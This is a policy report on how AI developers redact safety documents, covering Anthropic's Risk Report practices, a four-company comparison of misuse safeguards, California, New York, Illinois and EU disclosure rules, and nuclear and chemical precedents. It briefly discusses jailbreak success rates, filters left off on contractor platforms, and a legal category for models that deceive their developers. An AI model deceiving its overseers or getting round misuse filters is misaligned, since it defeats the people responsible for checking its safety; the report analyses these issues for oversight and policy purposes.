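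Some Anthropic employees can check what the public version leaves out. Under the July policy, Anthropic must give the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to all staff with regular clearance. Before July, all staff with regular clearance received the full text. Anthropic says it made the change because the company has grown and because some information may be both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to circulate so widely. Outside reviewers sometimes see more than the public too. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had a version with five passages that the public lacks, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

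Two hundred people is a lot to share a secret with, but it is a reasonable number for a check, since any of them can compare the two versions and object if the public one leaves out something important. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one executive who can receive such reports does not answer to the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. However, all 200 readers work for Anthropic, whose report they would be criticising, and the policy does not specify how the company picks them.

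### Four companies compared in 2025

By August 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had joined Anthropic in saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. All four therefore had to rely on safeguards. The AI Lab Watch blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) compared what they had disclosed. The table below combines its findings with Anthropic's own report. The entries describe models from May to August 2025 and may not reflect what the companies disclose now. The post does not assess Meta's safeguards.

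| Company and model | Safeguards named | Evidence of robustness | Notable gaps | Gaps marked, with a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4) | Classifiers, monitoring, vetting, rewards for reports, repair plan | Red-team hours, blocking rates, a trial with novices | Threat models; safeguards on partners' platforms | Yes: encouraging misuse; confidentiality |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5) | A plan centred on classifiers | Published, and "decent" in AI Lab Watch's view | Substance on security, including which attackers it could keep out | None reported |
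| Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) | Classifiers, though its report did not specify that they block harmful answers | None | Almost everything about its misuse safeguards | None reported |
| xAI (Grok 4) | "Filters" | Model answers 0% of harmful requests, or 1% with a jailbreak, without the filters | What the filters are and how well they work | None reported |

AI Lab Watch was rating safeguards, not secrecy, so a company marked "none reported" may still have given a reason. The differences in substance between the companies are still large. AI Lab Watch credits Anthropic and OpenAI with a reasonable outline of their plans, though not a full and valid safety case, and finds DeepMind's report nearly empty on the subject.

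xAI's figures show why a number needs its method beside it. An answer rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can ask again. If each attempt were independent, a hundred attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one answer. They may not be independent at all, and one answer may be useless to someone who needs fifty. Anthropic's figure of 50 hours for eight questions is much closer to what a misuse safety case needs, because it measures effort over a whole task.

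Outsiders can test a product even if its maker discloses little. AI Lab Watch points out that xAI's model did not refuse direct requests about making a chemical weapon, but concedes that the safeguards might be deliberately narrow and still effective. Unless the developer describes what the filters should block, a tester who gets an answer can't tell whether the filters failed or were never meant to block that request.

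### Marked redactions and silent omissions

When a redaction is marked, a critic can ask whether the conclusion depends on the missing passage, whether the stated reason for withholding it makes sense for that part of the document, and whether anyone outside the company has read it. Until somebody answers, the critic can treat the claim that the passage supports as unproven. If the company leaves the passage out without saying so, readers have no cue to ask these questions, and the claim looks as well supported as any other.

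Before publishing its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic gave Mythos 5, one of its own models, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the model's review objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that was among the most informative about whether its models behave as intended, and proposed publishing an abstracted version.

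A 24-minute review by a company's own product is weak evidence that a redaction was wrong, and the review disclosed this conflict of interest at the start. But Anthropic published the review and called its criticisms fair, and The Next Web then listed the redacted incident among the things that would settle doubts about the report. If Anthropic had removed the incident and every sign of it, no journalist would have known to ask about it.

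Readers have very little evidence for detecting unannounced omissions. In the February report's table of contents, the subsections on protections for the more capable models skip from 4.5.2.7 to 4.5.2.9. This is most likely a numbering mistake, but deleting a subsection could leave the same gap, and a more careful editor would have closed it by renumbering.

Some omissions occur because the developer doesn't know about the problem. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, The Next Web reports from the August document. Outside vendors had vetted them, but the 2025 safeguards report had described exemptions from the classifiers only for users whom Anthropic vetted by hand. The February report did not address these platforms.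 Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it still revised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low" and concluded that other such gaps were now more likely to exist.

The 200 employees would not have caught this gap by comparing the public and internal versions, because the internal analysis had missed it too. Someone had to know the contractor platforms and notice that the safety argument left them out. If the public version had described more fully where the classifiers ran, one of the 50,000 contractors might have pointed out the mistake. The added detail might also have drawn attackers to the vendors, where Anthropic now thinks an attacker could probably have got hired.

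In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi (2026) said the 186-page August report moderately improved his opinion of Anthropic, provided the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it", which he could not check. The disclosures count in Anthropic's favour because a company that routinely hid embarrassing facts would have been unlikely to voluntarily disclose the 133 million exchanges, but Anthropic could still have hidden something worse.

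Candour can also bring bad publicity. Anthropic's disclosure led to a headline about bioweapon filters, while a competitor with the same gap and a less detailed report would have drawn none. If readers punish developers for the gaps they disclose and overlook those they don't, developers will learn to disclose less.

There is still a reasonable argument for leaving redactions unmarked, because a mark can itself be a clue. A blacked-out paragraph under a heading about one partner's platform shows attackers where to start looking, and a redaction that first appears in a new edition suggests that something went wrong recently. One solution is to disclose that the material exists but hide its subject, as Anthropic does with its untitled appendix 7.7. Critics can't judge whether the appendix matters to the conclusion, but they can still ask someone who has read it.

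### Why a reason may have to be brief

A developer's reasons for withholding something can also reveal what it withheld. Suppose a developer removes a sentence about a group of accounts that its monitoring covers poorly. Attackers learn almost nothing if it gives "public safety" as the reason, but if it explains that the sentence would identify customers whose traffic it seldom reviews, they learn that such customers exist and are worth finding. That may be most of what the sentence would have told them.

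A thorough justification would reveal even more, because the developer would have to describe what an attacker could do with a passage to prove that it is dangerous. Even short labels can leak information if each is attached to a particular passage, since an attacker could skip those labeled "intellectual property" and probe those labeled "public safety". The joint explanation in the Mythos Preview report avoids this because readers cannot tell which redactions hide dangerous information.

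An October 2024 entry on a policy page that Anthropic (2026) keeps up to date describes the company's planned security controls. It mentions decoys for intruders, including fake model weights, but doesn't reveal where they are. Anthropic says it balanced transparency against the need to protect sensitive security details. A defender can disclose little more than this, and disclosing that decoys exist may deter some thieves.

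A brief reason is easy to write, and a company can misuse one, as Bayer did with its security label. It is still useful because it commits the developer to a justification that an employee or an outside reviewer with access can later compare with the withheld passage.

Developers can often say more about a weakness than about the reason for it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes a defence that Anthropic built to stop rivals from training models on Claude's output. Anthropic explained how the defence works and admitted that it was "not yet highly robust" against deliberate bypass. Readers learn that the weakness exists and roughly how serious the company thinks it is, but not how to exploit it.

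Anthropic gave brief reasons for both gaps in the 2025 appendix, but one is easier to challenge than the other. A critic can dispute its general description of the threats, or ask the experts it named what they advised. But Anthropic withheld details of the partners' platforms for "confidentiality reasons", which could mean a contract, a trade secret or a security weakness, and a critic would need to know which before objecting.

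## What do AI laws let developers keep from the public?

Anthropic writes its own rules for redacting its risk reports. Since January 2026, a California law has also limited what the largest developers may remove from some of their published safety documents. New York and Illinois have adopted almost the same wording. In the European Union, developers that sign a voluntary code give officials the full text and publish at most a summary.

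### California's redaction clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing how it sets risk thresholds, applies safeguards and responds to incidents. With every new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, for instance by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

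A developer may redact these documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the redacted text for five years.

This duty to explain is firmer than Anthropic's own commitment, and the grounds for withholding text are narrower. Anthropic accepts a contract with a partner as a reason. Such a contract is not a federal or state law, so a developer that relied on one under SB 53 would probably have to show that the passage also contained a trade secret. Embarrassment is not a permitted ground either, although SB 53 does not expressly rule it out as American transport law does.

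SB 53's redaction clause has a large gap, because much of what the law requires developers to publish is a summary. A developer that condenses a 200-page assessment into two pages leaves out nearly everything without redacting a word. The duty to explain applies when a developer "redacts information in a document", and probably doesn't cover details that were never in the document. So a developer with an awkward test result can redact it, which means marking the gap, justifying it and keeping the original text. Or it can leave the result out of the summary, which is easier and gives readers no sign that anything is missing.

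SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which limits how selective a summary can be. A developer that said its safeguards had held up in testing, but left out a test in which they failed, could be breaking the law. Unlike the redaction clause, this ban also covers documents the developer publishes voluntarily. But statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. An outsider would also have to know about the missing test to suspect a violation.

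### Incident reports

A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if somebody is in imminent danger. These reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request government documents. So are employees' reports under the AI law's whistleblower provisions and the regular summaries that large developers send the office about risks from using their models internally. The California Legislature said that releasing such information could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

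From January 2027, the office will publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. Few companies are large enough for the main duties to apply, so it will be hard to describe an incident in detail without revealing which company was involved.

The office will never hear about most failures of misuse safeguards. Under SB 53, an incident counts as critical if someone suffers harm from a catastrophic risk, if stolen weights or a loss of control lead to death or injury, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A universal jailbreak that nobody has yet used to hurt anyone fits none of these. The developer may know that its filters have failed and still have no duty under this clause to tell the state.

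### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's grounds for redaction, its duty to explain and its five-year retention period almost word for word. It also exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk from the state's public-records law. (The exemption for the summaries cites the wrong section of the act, apparently a drafting slip.)

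New York's framework requirement is a little stricter than California's. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each one. A vague framework could break New York's law, so a developer that wants to withhold a detail may have to redact it openly rather than leave it out. Since most large developers will probably publish one framework for both states, Californian readers may benefit too.

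Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the redaction clause, including the five-year period. Developers must publish frameworks from January 2028. Illinois also requires annual independent audits, and its exemptions from public-records law go further than the other two states' because they cover the auditors' notes and any unredacted audit report that officials hold.

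### Can officials read what the public cannot?

None of the three state laws has a clause that gives officials the unredacted safety documents, though earlier versions did. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to publish a redacted safety protocol, send the same version to the state's attorney general, and show the attorney general the full one on request. The full protocol would have been exempt from public-records law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and convened a group of experts to propose an alternative, according to a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and later SB 53.

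SB 1047 would have allowed redactions that were "reasonably necessary", which sounds looser than SB 53's "necessary", but the attorney general could have enforced that standard by reading the redacted passages. SB 53's stricter wording means little if nobody with the power to enforce it can see the text. SB 1047 would also have required developers to keep the full protocol for as long as the model was available plus five years. SB 53 requires five years but doesn't specify when they begin, so the full text might be gone while people are still using the model.

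New York's law changed in a similar way. *Guide to the RAISE Act* explains that the 2025 version required developers to give the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services access to the unredacted protocol on request. The 2026 replacement dropped this provision, but it authorised the new office that will administer the act to consider further reporting requirements, including having developers send it their frameworks, so a future rule might restore some access.

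In Illinois, auditors may read the unredacted versions of everything a developer publishes under the act, but the developer must send officials only a redacted copy of the auditor's report, within 30 days. Another clause gives officials access to the report on request, again "with redactions", which seems to add almost nothing. A similar clause in SB 1047 gave the attorney general the unredacted report. Yet the Illinois General Assembly also exempted unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" officials from public-records law, which suggests it expected officials to have some. A court may have to decide what officials can demand.

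There are good reasons to leave the full text with the developer. Each additional copy could be stolen, and foreign intelligence services would be interested in a government office that held records of several companies' unrepaired weaknesses. A state emergency agency may also have nobody who can judge the design of a filter. But the state could have access on request without storing a copy. Illinois lets a developer require auditors to read on its premises and restrict their note-taking, and an attorney general's expert could work under the same conditions.

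The law firm Akerman observed that neither California nor New York yet had a clear way to check that developers follow their own frameworks. Officials in those states can compare a company's public documents with one another, as any reader can, but they would need another legal power to compare those documents with what the company knows.

### The European approach

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that providers can show they comply by following a code of practice or by other means. The European Commission was due to start enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, with powers to demand information and access to models.

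The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each signatory to write a framework setting out its general approach and a report on each model covering the risks, the safeguards and the reasons for releasing the model. The model report comes closest to a safety case of all the documents these regimes require. The signatory gives both documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The office should have the model report by the time the model goes on the market.

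The public is entitled to much less. A signatory publishes summaries of its framework and model report only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make its safeguards less effective. The published summary of the model report should still describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms. The developer is the first to judge whether a summary is necessary, whereas SB 53 requires one for every new frontier model from a large developer.

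*Article 78* of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect the intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets they receive, including source code. It makes an exception for cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, such as revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also lists public and national security and the effective implementation of the Act among the interests that officials should protect.

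A critic writing for Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies. Officials have to show that the information they request is strictly necessary, a standard the Act doesn't define, while a company can often obstruct them just by claiming that the information is a trade secret. The critic was writing a year before enforcement was due to start, so for general-purpose models this was a prediction rather than a finding from actual cases. Obstruction is less of a risk with a developer that signed the code, since it has already agreed to hand over the unredacted report. The risk is greater with developers that comply in some other way, because officials may have to request each document and argue about it.

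A company that operates in both California and the European Union might redact a paragraph in California that the AI Office in Brussels has already read. The office could judge whether publishing the paragraph would be as dangerous as the company claims, but it would have to keep the contents confidential.

| Regime | Who outside the company can demand the full text | Grounds for withholding | Duty to explain | Who can challenge a redaction | Maximum penalty |
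|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | Nobody, under the act itself | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with law | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Nobody, under the act itself | Same as California | Same as California | Attorney general | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
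| SB 315, Illinois (frameworks and audits from 2028) | The auditor | Same as California | Same as California | Attorney general; the auditor can report a breach | Same as New York |
| EU code of practice and AI Act | AI Office | From public summaries: details that would weaken safeguards, sensitive commercial information | None for public summaries | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act |
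| SB 1047, California (vetoed in 2024) | Attorney general | Public safety, trade secrets, information confidential by law | None in the redaction clause | Attorney general | Never in force |

### Can an outsider contest a redaction?

Suppose a developer in California removes a paragraph about how it monitors accounts, citing "public safety." A university researcher suspects that the paragraph really reports a poor test result and wants someone to check.

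She cannot sue for the penalty, because under SB 53 only the attorney general can. The New York and Illinois acts explicitly state that they create no private right of action. A public-records request would probably fail too, since the state has no copy of the paragraph unless it obtained one in an investigation.

She can complain to the attorney general, who could argue that a document with an unnecessary redaction is not the "compliant document" that the law requires. But the attorney general sees the same blacked-out paragraph that she does, and would have to open an investigation or bring a case to get the original. The developer must keep the original text for five years, which preserves the evidence, but an attorney general probably wouldn't pursue a single paragraph based only on a suspicion.

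An employee who has read the unredacted text is better placed than the public to challenge a redaction. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general, with reasonable cause, that the developer has broken the law. A redaction made only to avoid embarrassment would break it. Illinois has similar protections and adds an auditor who can compare the redacted and unredacted versions. The audit covers compliance with the section of the act that contains the redaction rule, so the auditor could report an unjustified redaction. The developer may redact the audit report, but only on the same grounds. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

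EU citizens and residents can also ask the European Commission for documents it holds, under a 2001 regulation, and can go to court if it refuses. The Commission may refuse to protect commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The researcher would probably lose a request for the details of a safeguard, and might do better asking for test results that reveal nothing about its design. But a judge could consider the public interest in disclosing the text, which no clause in the American acts provides for.

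The penalties may not deter a developer that expects to win such disputes. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### Does "trade secret" cover safety evidence?

SB 1047 used the California Civil Code's definition of a trade secret, which covers information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. SB 53 doesn't define the term, but a California court would probably start from the same definition.

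Much of a misuse safety case could qualify as a trade secret. A filter's design and settings are obvious candidates. A set of test questions may have taken experts months to write, and a rival could save that time by copying it. A competitor could learn from red-team results which protections are not worth building. Even knowing that a method failed can be commercially valuable if it was expensive to find out.

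Other parts of a safety case are harder to classify as trade secrets. Developers must include their risk thresholds in the published framework, and they would struggle to explain how a competitor could profit from learning what level of harm they consider tolerable. They would have the same difficulty with who was on the red team and how the company paid them. Residual weaknesses are more difficult to classify. A competitor could use one in advertising, but the damage would come from customers learning that the product is less safe than they thought, and a law meant to inform the public about risk should not treat that as a reason for secrecy. The acts do not settle whether developers can withhold a weakness on this ground.

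The word "necessary" should also keep redactions narrow. If a filter's architecture is a trade secret, the developer has good reason to redact it, but also redacting the filter's failure rate goes further than the secret requires, unless that rate would reveal the design.

The trade secret ground for withholding information shouldn't cover most of what a critic needs, but a developer can apply it too broadly with little risk of being caught. If a passage does qualify, the three state laws do not require the developer to weigh its commercial value against the public's need to know. Anthropic said it did weigh the two in its Mythos Preview report, so its voluntary standard was stricter than the law in this respect.

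### The allegation against OpenAI

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reported the dispute for Fortune in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. The dispute concerns assessments that OpenAI promised in a framework, which it published in May to comply with the law. The framework commits the company to rating each new model from one to three in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

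OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing these ratings for any of them. It did publish assessments of GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra's cyber risk "critical", the highest level. According to the Midas Project, the older policy has no assessment for loss of control, so one of the four promised categories was missing.

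OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulatory requirements. OpenAI might therefore argue that assessments under the Preparedness Framework also fulfil the newer document. But SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework, and the newer document describes ratings that do not appear in the reports.

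The published documents don't show whether OpenAI did the ratings and kept them private or never did them. If it never did them, it may have broken its framework. If it did, the dispute would be over whether it had to include the results in the summaries that SB 53 requires with each new model. In either case, OpenAI had not redacted anything in the ordinary sense, so the duty to explain redactions had not been triggered.

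The Midas Project could spot the missing ratings because OpenAI had published a specific promise to check against. If OpenAI had promised only to assess serious risks appropriately, critics would have had little to check. Critics can hold developers to their published promises without access to secrets, but this gives developers a reason to promise less. New York's requirement to describe procedures in detail should make that harder from 2027.

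### The White House's unpublished framework

Governments can also keep their own standards secret. According to Semafor, the White House says it has discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for evaluating the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, but does not plan to publish the details. It is asking developers to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release. Politico's sources said the vetting would cover only American developers' leading products and exempt cheaper AI software.

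AI safety advocates criticised the secrecy. A Semafor columnist who defended the White House conceded that governments do not approve medicines or test car safety by secret methods, and that secrecy here does not inspire confidence. But he thought critics were wrong to suspect the government of hiding something important, because the science is too immature for there to be much to hide. He saw the guidelines as mainly useful for giving the government early warning of what new models can do. That knowledge could help with both cyber attack and defence, and the government would want to keep it private anyway.

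The standard's immaturity is a weak reason for keeping it secret, though it explains why the secrecy may not matter much. Outside experts can improve a rough first attempt, and if it contains little, attackers would learn little from it. National security is a better reason, because the choice of tests could reveal which offensive capabilities the government is looking for, and developers could train their models to do well on tests they had seen.

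Those concerns justify withholding the test tasks, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold the criteria, such as which risks the evaluation covers, what level of capability causes concern and what happens when a model reaches it. OpenAI and Anthropic have already discussed the framework with the White House, so companies whose models it may cover know more about the standard than the public does. If one of them later announces that its model has been through the government's evaluation, customers won't be able to tell how much that means.

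## How do nuclear and chemical regulators handle safety documents too sensitive to publish?

British nuclear regulators read a company's full text before agreeing with the company what to make public, whereas California's attorney general normally sees only an AI developer's redacted documents. The British regulators do this in Generic Design Assessment (GDA), a review of a new reactor design that can start before anyone has chosen a site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) examines safety and security, and the Environment Agency examines waste and pollution. The review is voluntary and takes about four years, and the company pays for it. It was still in use in March 2026, when the Environment Agency published *GDA Step 2 of the Holtec International SMR-300* (2026).

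### How a reactor's safety case becomes two documents

The company has to give the regulators everything they need, including its suppliers' trade secrets. Under the Environment Agency's *New nuclear power plants*, it marks sensitive material, explains why it is sensitive, and preferably puts it in separate annexes. The public version must leave out "sensitive nuclear information", as defined in Britain's 2001 anti-terrorism act, and "should" leave out commercially confidential information, which is a slightly less strict requirement.

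The company first decides what to redact, but it must agree with the regulators what it will publish. The regulators have the original, so they can object if a redaction hides something that isn't sensitive, though they don't necessarily check every line. For example, General Nuclear System, a joint venture of the Chinese firm CGN and the French firm EDF, put a Chinese reactor design called the UK HPR1000 through the review between 2017 and 2022. On the web page for the design's *Pre-Construction Safety Report*, the company said it had made its own judgements about what to redact, in line with official guidance.

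In its *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024), the Office for Nuclear Regulation asks companies not to overprotect information, because doing so complicates handling and may cause delays. A company that wants a quick decision therefore has an incentive to redact sparingly.

Members of the public can also ask the regulators for withheld material under freedom of information law. Even when material carries a secrecy marking, the regulators must consider whether releasing it would be in the public interest. The Environment Agency cannot use commercial confidentiality to withhold information about emissions. If it has to release something, it moves the material from the confidential annex to the public file.

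The regulators also publish their own objections, with sensitive details redacted. They grade each objection by seriousness: a query asks for clarification, an observation identifies a potential shortfall that the company must fix, and an issue could prevent approval. The public can read the observations and issues along with the company's plans for resolving them, so outsiders can follow the company's response without having the full text. In safety-case terms, these objections are defeaters raised by people who have seen the secret parts.

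### What the public did with its version

Under the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Comments Process* (2023), the company puts its documents on a website, with explanations for non-technical readers, and invites public comments. It gives each comment a reference number and aims to reply within 30 days, with a copy to the regulators. If a full answer would reveal something sensitive, the company should answer as far as it can and explain why it may have redacted the rest. Anyone who prefers to stay anonymous can write to the regulators' joint office, which forwards the comment without contact details.

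ONR does not intend the exchange of comments and answers to become a continuing debate. A person who finds an answer inadequate has to submit another comment. A company that dislikes one of ONR's decisions can take its complaint as far as the Chief Nuclear Inspector.

The UK HPR1000 reactor received 73 comments in nearly four years. In its press release *Comments process on UK HPR1000 nuclear technology ends*, Bradwell B, the company that hoped to build the reactor in Essex, said the response was similar to that in earlier assessments. Many comments were about whether Britain needed nuclear power or whether the Essex site was suitable, neither of which the review covered.

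Some comments were technical. One person asked why the design had no core catcher, a structure that holds molten fuel that escapes the reactor vessel. According to the UK HPR1000's *Common comment themes*, the design instead floods the space around the vessel with water to keep the fuel inside, and chapter 13 of the public safety report gives further details. An expert could check that answer for flaws. People who asked about cyber security learned much less. The company told them that a separate security report identified the threats and protections, and that ONR would approve the design only if it found these appropriate.

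The Environment Agency ran its own 12-week consultation in early 2021 and received 52 responses, 34 from individuals and 18 from organisations. It had by then listed six potential issues that might need resolving before construction and 45 lesser findings for a future operator to deal with. By the final decision in February 2022, none of the six issues remained, but there were still 45 findings.

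The Environment Agency's *Generic design assessment of the UK HPR1000 design* (2022) says the six issues were closed because the company and its fuel supplier provided new information and ONR found no related problem of its own. The agency considered every response, according to its *Assessing new nuclear power station designs*, but neither summary attributes any change to a comment. The comments may still have had an effect, since the wording of individual findings could have changed while their number stayed the same, and the agency answered the responses in a longer document.

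Specialists at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) had a much more visible effect than public commenters. According to ONR's *Summary of the Step 4 Assessment of the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022), more than 40 inspectors worked on the final stage. Over the whole review, ONR asked 1,681 questions, about 23 for every public comment, identified 56 potential shortfalls, and spent about £9.3 million on outside technical help. Work done for the assessment led the company to make 95 design modifications. Even so, ONR checked only a sample of the documents, because the company submitted more than 3,400 in the final stage.

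It is hard to tell whether secrecy reduced the number of useful public comments, because the public safety report runs to more than 30 chapters and few people outside the industry have the skill and spare time to check them. The public version let those few try, and it let everyone else see what the regulators were asking. But the 73 comments suggest that volunteers are unlikely to find most of the errors in an AI safety case.

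### American nuclear secrets

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, sorts protected information into categories and sets conditions for access to each. The table draws on the NRC's *Information Security* and the regulations.

| Category | What it covers | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Classified information | Restricted Data, which would help someone make nuclear weapons, and National Security Information | People with a security clearance at the right level and a need to know |
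| Safeguards Information | Physical protection of operating reactors, spent fuel shipments and other radioactive material | People with a need to know who pass an FBI criminal records check and a background check, with exemptions for some occupations |
| Sensitive unclassified non-safeguards information | Trade secrets, personal details, legal advice and other material that is generally not public | Depends on the kind of information; no single clearance applies |

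The categories depend on the information's subject, so a description of a reactor's guards is Safeguards Information whether it makes the company look good or bad. Under the American AI laws, by contrast, a developer decides for each passage whether a broad ground for withholding, such as "public safety", applies.

The NRC may treat an "uncompensated" weakness in a plant's physical protection, meaning one that no other measure makes up for, as classified, even if the plant otherwise handles no classified material. The decision depends on the kind of weakness and its possible consequences. The closest equivalent in AI is a weakness in a safeguard that has no fix and no second layer of protection behind it. If monitoring reliably catches anyone who exploits the weakness, the argument for the strictest secrecy is weaker.

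Safeguards Information is not classified, but the NRC protects it almost as strictly as the lowest level of classified material. Under the regulation in the eCFR, access requires a need to know, an FBI check and evidence that the person is trustworthy, so an outside engineer could qualify without a full security clearance. A 2005 law widened the range of people who must give fingerprints before getting access, and rules that the NRC completed in 2008 added a category called Safeguards Information–Modified Handling.

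A critic will usually find it harder to establish a need to know than a clean record. For classified information, the eCFR defines need to know as needing the material to perform or assist in an authorised government function, which doesn't obviously include checking whether the government is right. Someone who already holds the information decides whether a person needs to know it. In contested licensing hearings, the originator of Modified Handling material makes that decision first.

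An AI regulator could easily adopt the background checks, but it would do better to write its own definition of "need to know" that expressly includes looking for mistakes in the developer's argument.

### Chemical sites in Britain

Chemical regulators deal with many more sites than nuclear regulators do, and with the people who live next to them. Britain's main rules are the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations, which cover chemical works, refineries and large fuel depots. Operators of the most hazardous sites must write a safety report showing that they have identified the possible major accidents and taken the measures needed to prevent them.

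The 1999 version of COMAH put these reports on a public register. An operator could ask the regulator to keep parts of its report off the register for reasons of security or commercial confidentiality. As with reactors, an official who had the full report decided whether to allow this. If the official agreed, the operator had to supply an edited version for the public.

The 2015 version of the regulations gives the public less by default. Regulators keep a short online entry for every site, describing in simple terms what the site does and its main dangers. Anyone who wants the safety report itself has to ask for it. The regulations implement a European directive, Seveso III, under which people should still get an amended report, such as a non-technical summary, when secrecy prevents release of the full one. That summary has to cover the general hazards and the possible effects of a major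 accident on people and the environment.

Operators of the most hazardous sites must also tell people nearby, without being asked, what to do in an accident, such as which siren to listen for and whether to stay indoors. An attacker would instead want the drawing that shows which valve would cause the accident, and people nearby don't need that. Operators can therefore write separate versions for different readers fairly easily. AI developers will find this harder, because a critic of a misuse safeguard often wants the same detail as an attacker.

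### The American reading rooms

In the United States, 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required plants with large quantities of certain dangerous chemicals to write risk management plans. Each plan had to include a worst-case scenario estimating how far a toxic cloud or explosion could reach and how many people lived within that distance. About 15,000 plants had to file by June 1999, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) originally intended to put the plans online.

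The FBI and the chemical industry objected that a searchable national database would let terrorists rank targets by how many people an attack could kill. Supporters of publication replied that the hazards already existed, and that public pressure would make companies reduce them. The EPA agreed not to post the scenarios, but freedom of information law might have forced it to give the electronic files to someone who would post them.

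In August 1999 Congress closed that route with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act. The EPA and the Justice Department issued rules a year later and set up at least 50 reading rooms around the country, where anyone with photo identification could sign in and read the scenarios on paper. Visitors could take notes but could not photocopy or remove the documents.

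A visitor could read the scenarios for ten plants a month, anywhere in the country, plus those for plants in or threatening the area where the visitor lived or worked. These limits fit the threat quite well, because a resident worried about one local plant could read everything about it, while someone trying to rank all 15,000 plants would have needed 125 years. A group could have divided the work, but its members would have had to show identification each time.

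But 50 reading rooms are not many for a country the size of the United States. A resident might have to take a day off work and drive for hours to read a few pages, and could not take a copy to show an engineer. These obstacles would likely keep away even people who badly wanted the information, so a lack of visitors would be poor evidence of a lack of public interest.

The rest of each risk management plan stayed public, but the EPA took it offline after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

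### The explosion at West, Texas

On the evening of 17 April 2013, a fire broke out at a fertiliser company's storage building in the small town of West, Texas. Volunteer firefighters arrived within minutes. About 20 minutes after the first report, roughly 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded. The blast killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. It wrecked a nursing home, an apartment building and part of a school.

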